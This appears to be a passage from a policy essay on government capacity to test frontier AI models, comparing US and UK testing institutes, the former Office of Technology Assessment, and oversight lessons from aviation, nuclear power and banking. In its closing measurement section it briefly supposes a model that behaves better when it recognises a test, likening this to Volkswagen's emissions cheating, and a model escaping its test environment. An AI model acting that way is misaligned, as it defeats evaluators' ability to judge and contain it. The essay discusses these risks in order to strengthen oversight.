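The centre may be losing its independence. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also press the centre for a test result that justified a restriction, since this administration has fought Anthropic in court and shut down its best product for 18 days.

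The other interpretation is that the experts are gaining influence, and perhaps money. In June the Commerce Department acted on a jailbreak whose results Anthropic's small model, Haiku, could match. A tester working near the decision-makers might have pointed this out before the order went out. That is speculation, but experts' independence is of little use if nobody consults them.

AISI is a useful comparison because it also has close ties to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister in May. But AISI publishes tests of leading American models, so anyone can check whether ministers are describing them fairly. Political supervision is much more worrying when findings are not published. If CAISI published at least a dated summary of each test, altering a finding would be risky even if its staff worked in the White House.

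The move also takes three senior people out of a small office that has no permanent leader and may soon have more work. On 9 October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The government will need people with the skill to understand those reports.

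### Seventeen days without early access

AISI had a more stable year, but in September it learned that its access to new models depended little on its own merits. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An administration official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that the company hadn't submitted a model.

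AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was asked in Parliament about a withheld model. He had no law to invoke, and on 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed its request.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. That matches the time between the first news of the request and the news of its reversal, so AISI probably went without some models for longer. The reversal allows companies to share their models but doesn't require them to.

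AISI kept its expertise, staff and simulated network during those weeks, but its most recent results were for older models. A British law could require companies to provide access, and a company could then cite that law if Washington asked it to refuse. But if the United States used export controls instead of a request, the company would have to break either British or American law.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help British testing firms meet official standards, support the government when it buys testing services, and do more research on how to verify AI systems and trace what agents do. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. The proposed work would make AISI useful even when the US government did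 not cooperate, but it would not show British officials what an unreleased model can do.

### Experts for legislators

Experts in the executive branch don't automatically help the people who write laws. In July the House of Commons business and trade committee asked to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and the future of work. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that the request went unconfirmed for almost two months and that AISI then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. One mishandled request may mean only that AISI was busy. But the same committee later failed to get METR's redacted evidence from Anthropic, so within six months it had struggled to learn from both a developer and its own government's experts.

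The US Congress used to have its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports over 23 years. Committee heads requested the studies, and a board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary.

This arrangement let the office contradict the executive. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base national policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office stood by it because it worked for Congress. CAISI is part of the executive branch, so an employee who reached an equally unwelcome conclusion today would be reporting it to the White House.

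Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. The office cost $22m a year at the time, or about $45m in today's money. That is slightly less than Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

The rest of Congress's expertise has shrunk too. Committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, according to Noveck's December 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*. The three agencies that do research and budget analysis for Congress have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Legislative funding grew by 8% over the past decade, and 27% of the budget now goes to the Capitol Police and building renovation. These cuts, which have little to do with AI, help explain why an aide with a 270-page bill turns to a company for help.

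A science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, now does part of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The team started in 2019 with 49 people and has grown to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the publication Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but doesn't fully replace the OTA.

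Germany kept its equivalent office, which produced one of the world's first parliamentary studies of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in the meantime, so the field had already changed by the time members read the study. An office like this can give legislators an explanation of how language models work that stays useful for years, but it can't keep them up to date on what the newest model does.

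None of this shows that legislatures with technical offices write better laws. Germany and the United States differ in many other ways, and nobody randomly assigned the OTA's reports to bills. Zelizer's experiment is better evidence. A briefing from a staff member who, like the OTA's analysts, had no product to sell turned legislators against a badly drafted bill.

Congress also gets technical expertise through outside organizations. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical knowledge in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. The Foundation for American Innovation trains existing congressional staff, sometimes with trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

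Critics object that these programmes often have links to the technology industry. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reported that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies supporting a separate group of AI fellows placed through a scientific association. Such links can matter even if fellows take no instructions from funders, because a funder can choose people who already share its views.

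Kosar broadly supports the fellowships, especially if fellows stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on private money for staff it could hire itself. I suspect the reason is mostly political. Legislative spending is a tiny part of the federal budget, but voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, and few politicians want to argue for more.

Some outside help costs almost nothing. Noveck describes a scheme in which the Federation of American Scientists recruited more than 600 volunteer scientists, who supplied information and questions for over 40 congressional hearings. Good questions could even narrow the access gap a little. A witness might dodge a vague question about safety, but if a member asks when the company first saw a model break into an outside system, the witness has to give a date or visibly refuse.

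### What the proposals would fix

| Proposal | Which gap it narrows | Cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revive the OTA | Expertise, in Congress | About $100m a year | Reports arrive too late; Congress cuts its funding again |
| Raise testers' pay | Expertise, in testing bodies | $36.5m a year for 100 staff, on the figures above | Companies outbid it, especially with shares |
| Secondments and fellowships | Expertise, for a year or two | Little public money | Loyalty to a past or future employer; knowledge goes out of date |
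| Create an expert agency | Both, if the law gives it power to demand information | Depends on its remit; far more than CAISSI's $10m | Congress doesn't pass it, or a president controls it |

Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, the source of the $100m estimate for the OTA, says a new office would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s. Congress never repealed the law that created the old office, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing its board. The old office's full assessments often took a year or more, which is too slow for a bill about this year's models. A new office would need to answer most questions in days, as the old one sometimes did, and save long studies for subjects that change slowly, such as how to design an audit.

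A revived Office of Technology Assessment would serve Congress, which has passed no frontier AI law, while the states have passed several. According to Transformer, legislators in 48 states have introduced 1,346 AI bills this year. Most of those legislators would benefit from the office only if it published its work and their staff had time to read it.

Higher pay is more likely to work in testing bodies, where a few very good people can find what dozens of ordinary ones miss. But CAISI needs more money for other things, and more stability, before it needs higher salaries. Matching AISI's budget would cost $70m a year, much of which could go on computing and more posts at existing salaries. Nobody is likely to leave a company for any salary if the director may be gone within days and the results may never be published.

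Secondments bring in knowledge that training courses can't, because someone who has just left a frontier developer knows what its internal models could recently do. Britain has fellowships that encourage people in industry to spend a year in the public sector. A secondee is probably still bound by her employer's confidentiality rules, so she can explain how companies test models in general but not what her own company found. If she is going back afterwards, she also has a reason not to embarrass the company. Governments could ask secondees to sell shares, as Hogarth did. They could also keep secondees away from decisions about their employer, but that would exclude the people who know most about the company.

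The most ambitious proposal comes from Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want Congress to create an expert federal agency to enforce rules on data, competition, cloud computing and AI safety, including safety testing and transparency. They argue that the United States has spent decades stretching old laws to cover new technologies, and that AI companies benefit from gaps in the current rules in these areas. Unlike the other proposals, this one could give the same people the skill to test a model and the legal right to access it.

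A broad agency would also be slow to build and would have to recruit from the same small pool of technical experts as everyone else. If Congress gave it duties on privacy, competition and safety at once, frontier testing might end up as one small team among many, as it is now in the EU AI Office. It would be quicker to start with a narrow law that made CAISI permanent, funded it properly and required companies to give it access, but that law would not address most of the problems Ramzanali and Lenhart want to solve.

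Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers police themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. An industry-funded body could presumably offer salaries closer to the industry's own, which would ease the hiring problem, but it would depend on the companies for its budget. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it and federal law backs it. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that any national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

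No institutional design fully protects experts from politicians who don't want to hear from them. Congress set up the OTA by statute and gave it a bipartisan board, but still closed it by withholding its budget. A statute would still help CAISI, because the commerce secretary renamed it and changed its mission in 2025 without needing to ask Congress. The White House has since begun moving CAISI's senior staff in much the same way.

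## Evidence from aviation, nuclear power and finance

Aircraft makers, nuclear plant operators and banks also know more about their products than their regulators do, and governments have spent decades trying to deal with this gap. After a serious failure, investigators can usually get the company's internal records and compare what it knew with what the regulator knew, which outsiders can seldom do for AI.

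### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs in the United States. It has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees at the time of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of just over 40 people oversaw them. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8bn.

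The FAA handed more of the certification work to Boeing's delegates as the MAX project went on. The delegates were responsible for 28 of the 87 certification plans at first and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA's technical staff didn't know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

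The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 final report shows how little the FAA's delegates at Boeing had helped. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the delegates knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

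In a $2.5bn settlement with prosecutors in 2021, Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

But the FAA's lack of knowledge explains only the first MAX crash, not the second. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. The FAA knew the most important fact about the aircraft and still made the wrong decision. Similarly, Commerce officials could have used their own testers in June but apparently didn't.

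### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including changes to systems like MCAS. The law also made it illegal for managers to interfere with delegates and let the FAA approve each delegate individually. It stopped the agency from delegating the review of certain critical features before it had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would behave.

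These reforms kept delegation and fixed specific faults in it, but they were aimed mostly at design, and the next failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed inadequate training and oversight at Boeing, and also found that the FAA's audits and enforcement had been ineffective. The FAA had been issuing the final safety certificate for every new MAX itself since 2019, and it didn't let Boeing resume part of that work until September 2025.

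The American AI laws rely on company staff in a similar way, since a developer chooses the tests, runs them and reports the results. However, a delegate at Boeing has a legal duty to the FAA, and the FAA can take back any part of the work. An engineer who tests a model for a frontier developer has no comparable duty to California, and California has no testers who could take over.

### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

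Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own staff, called resident inspectors, at the American nuclear power plants it regulates. There are normally at least two at each of a little over 50 sites, or more than 100 in total. They walk around the plant, watch maintenance, attend the operator's meetings and read its internal reports of faults.

Federal rules give these inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The operator must provide free office space and can't warn its staff that an inspector is coming. METR's team at Anthropic has a similar desk and access, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. An NRC inspector works for the government, and the operator can't ask her to leave.

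An inspector who spends years at one plant may come to see its problems as normal, or may not want to make trouble for people she sees every day. The NRC therefore moves resident inspectors after at most seven years. It also bars its employees from owning shares in the companies it regulates, and sends in specialists and managers who don't know the people at the plant. A drawback of rotation is that each new inspector needs time to learn the plant.

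An inspector can still see signs of a problem and not recognise it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The Government Accountability Office found that the resident inspectors had known about acid deposits and air filters clogged with corrosion particles, but that these signs had not caused alarm. The operator had also given the NRC inaccurate information, for which the NRC fined it more than $5m.

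The NRC was also partly to blame, because of a decision made at headquarters. Its staff had wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency agreed to wait until mid-February. Its inspector general concluded that it had done so in large part to save the operator money. Rotating inspectors every few years does not address that kind of deference.

An AI regulator that copied this system would have to shorten the rotation, because seven years is longer than ChatGPT has existed. Because there are so few frontier developers, it would also soon send inspectors who knew one company's secrets to a direct rival. This is less of a risk for nuclear operators, which mostly don't compete on secret technology.

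### Bank examiners

Large American banks also have government examiners assigned to them full time. Federal law lets banks give examiners confidential legal documents without losing the right to withhold them from people who sue. A similar law for AI would be worthwhile, because fear of lawsuits may be one reason developers don't share risk-test results.

Even dozens of examiners can miss a large risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank lost $6.2bn on complex trades in 2012. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trading unit out of its regular reports. The unit exceeded its risk limit in January, then switched to a new model that cut its reported risk by about half. The bank mentioned the new model to its examiners, who didn't question it.

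Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42bn in a single day, even though examiners had already found many of its problems. It had 31 open supervisory warnings at the time, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The review concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and hadn't done enough to make it fix the problems they did see. An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, with many correct findings but no deadlines for acting on them.

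### How banks prepare for stress tests

A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession. The Federal Reserve does this in four steps:

1. It writes a scenario, for example one in which unemployment reaches 10% and house prices fall by a third.
2. Banks submit detailed data on their loans and trading.
3. The Fed's own models estimate each bank's losses and income over the next nine quarters.
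4. The projected fall in the bank's capital ratio (its capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets) helps to set how much extra capital it must hold.

If a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 8% in a Federal Reserve stress test, the bank must hold a buffer of about 4 percentage points on top of the basic minimum of 4.5%. In 2025 the Fed tested 22 banks. It projected that they would lose about $550bn and that their combined ratio would fall by 1.8 points, with all 22 staying above the minimum.

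Banks that know when they will be assessed can improve their figures temporarily. Cornett, Minnick and colleagues found in *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (2020) that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter when the test began, and then reversed much of the improvement. A court-appointed examiner found that Lehman Brothers had similarly improved its quarterly accounts before its collapse in 2008, using short-term deals to take about $50bn off its balance sheet at the end of one quarter.

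Banks could also prepare for the Fed's models by buying assets that the models treat as safer than they are, so the Fed long kept important details of the models secret. Banks sued, objecting that they had to meet a requirement they couldn't predict or challenge. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing the models and asking for comments on its scenarios. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who had overseen the Silicon Valley Bank review, objected that this would weaken the test.

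Anyone who tests AI models faces the same choice, including the National Security Agency with its classified cyber benchmark. The banks' experience suggests a compromise in which the government publishes its method and threshold but keeps the specific questions secret and changes them often.

### What FINRA is

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants to model an AI standards body on FINRA, a private nonprofit with about 4,000 staff that regulates American broker-dealers (firms that buy and sell securities for customers). FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine them or bar people from the industry. Firms fund it through fees, and the law requires nearly all broker-dealers that deal with the public to join.

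The SEC, the US markets regulator, must approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. For the same reason, a private body with power over an AI company's products would presumably need a public agency above it.

FINRA's record is mixed. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to act against dealers who kept prices artificially favourable to themselves, and forced it to give people from outside the industry a majority on its board. FINRA has now asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), though this is a small news site and its account needs confirmation. FINRA and its predecessor also examined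 Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering the fraud in his investment business. The SEC missed it too, despite several detailed complaints, so putting a public agency in charge of an industry regulator doesn't guarantee that fraud will be caught.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, sets out these terms:

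- The industry would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford top technical staff and enough computing power. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI.
- A model would count as "frontier-class" if it passed certain scores on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update regularly. Models from startups and universities that scored lower would be exempt.
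- Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.
- The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would revise them perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write secret tests without the developers' help.
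- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

InternetUA's *Контроль за найпотужнішим ШІ* (2026) reports that Hassabis told *The Economist* a purely industry organisation would be inadequate, but an ordinary government agency would be too slow and short of resources. CAISI's $10m budget and lack of a director support his point about government agencies.

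The resemblance to FINRA is loose:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's body |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | More than 3,000 | A handful |
| Membership | Required by law | Voluntary at first |
| Main job | Policing firms' conduct | Testing products before release |
| What it enforces | Federal securities law, and its own rules once the SEC has approved them | Tests it writes itself |
| Who supervises it | The SEC | The federal government, through an agency he doesn't name |

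FINRA has little role in approving new investment products, as Politico noted in reporting summarised by The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary*. So its record offers little evidence about whether an industry-funded body can stop a dangerous product from reaching the market, which is what Hassabis wants such a body to do.

The small number of firms is probably a bigger problem than the funding. If six developers shared the cost equally, each would supply about 17% of the budget, so a threat to leave would matter. No brokerage has that kind of power over FINRA. The six rivals would, however, have a reason to report one another's shortcuts if they could see them.

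Testing before release would also miss most internal deployment.

### Who supports it

Besides Altman, Musk and Nadella, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark posted favourably about the plan in July. But according to The Next Web, none of the largest AI companies has formally endorsed or opposed it.

David Sacks called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He prefers something like the Motion Picture Association, which runs the voluntary film rating system, and said in August that Musk supports this approach.

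Mark Zuckerberg discussed the plan with Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. Two anonymous sources gave Politico different accounts of the call. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the regulator. Another person said that Trump had placed the call, and that Zuckerberg hadn't asked him to change course, only that the regulator's appointees share the president's light-touch approach. Meta declined to comment. In an essay that month, Zuckerberg argued that delaying a model's release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. He may be right that delay carries a risk, but nobody has published an estimate of it to compare with the risk of releasing a dangerous model.

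In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* judged that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator. Officials drafted an executive order to create one, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The September pact has taken its place for now. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pact's six signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but with no deadline for the auditors to finish.

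### The case for a law and an agency first

Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA depends on federal law and a public agency, and they cite two sources in support. The former Treasury official Graham Steele thinks self-regulation can be only a small part of a wider system. The campaign group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC behind it, and expects that a version for AI without an agency would be weaker still.

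Hassabis asks for federal oversight and expects the tests to become compulsory, so the criticism applies mainly to the voluntary first stage. That stage could last a long time, because he does not specify who would decide that the tests work well enough to be made compulsory, and the companies would have a reason to argue that they are not ready.

A coordinated slowdown would need a law even sooner, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Courts have given FINRA and the stock exchanges some protection from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. An AI body without such a supervisor probably couldn't count on the same protection.

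In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a system needs an able institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it, and that it works less well if any of these is weak. Hassabis's plan provides a strong institution but, at first, no enforcement. Mitch and colleagues expect an industry-led certification scheme for AI to achieve only medium to low security, and government-enforced rules to achieve high security. These ratings are judgments about how well each approach would protect AI systems from theft and misuse. The government option also puts the heaviest burden on companies.

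### California's independent verifiers

California's system could have several independent organisations that verify AI risks, each approved by the state, rather than one body that all developers belong to. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the state will soon start designating and overseeing these verifiers under a law called SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have given developers that earned certification a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. A public authority would have approved each verifier's plan and could have withdrawn its approval.

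This puts the verifiers under government oversight from the start, which Hassabis's body would lack at first. It also lets the state replace a bad verifier without closing the whole system. Illinois's compulsory audits could create demand for the same organisations.

Competition between verifiers could also make them lenient if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid credit rating agencies for ratings and could take their business to a rival agency. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

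An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants began to pollute less. California could copy all three changes. Assigning auditors would be the easiest, but repeating an alignment test would be much harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney.

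### What AI can't yet measure

Aviation and nuclear regulators can specify how much risk is acceptable. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The NRC aims for less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Banks have capital ratios. No comparable figure exists for a frontier model, and if a law set one, nobody would know how to test whether a model met it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about one proposed federal framework, whose audits and severe-risk tests depend on methods and qualified assessors that don't yet exist.

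Getting valid results from tests of AI models is harder than running enough tests. To show with 95% confidence that a model does something dangerous in fewer than one in a million tasks, a tester needs about three million tasks in a row without a failure. That number is feasible, since Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts this summer. But the tasks have to resemble real use, someone has to notice any failures, and the model mustn't behave better because it has recognised the test. A bank can tidy its accounts before a stress test, but the test doesn't change how its loans perform. Volkswagen, however, programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen knew about the deception, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently when tested.

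Agreed measurements can also make a system seem safer than it is. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX used the standard methods, but its assumption about how quickly pilots would react was wrong.

Regulators in older industries also learn from accidents. The 737 MAX took about five years to certify, and the aircraft that crashed had the same design as the rest of the fleet, so the investigators' findings applied to all of them. A frontier model may have a successor within months, so by the time investigators had explained how one model escaped from its test environment, the developer could be using another that behaves differently. The investigation would still be useful for assessing practices that change more slowly, such as how the company isolates its tests and whether anyone reads the logs.

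### Cases chosen because they failed

The 737 MAX, Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank are well documented because they went wrong. Congress does not hold inquiries into aircraft that company engineers certified correctly, so a list of famous failures makes delegation look more dangerous than it is. The FAA's delegates did most of its certification work for decades. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airliner had an accident that killed more than one person. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, but that record would be hard to explain if delegation usually produced unsafe aircraft. No American nuclear plant has had a damaged core since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

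A fair test would compare similar products that received different amounts of government scrutiny. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser came close to this for banks in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more of supervisors' time than banks of the same size in districts with larger banks. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, and grew as fast and were as profitable as the others.
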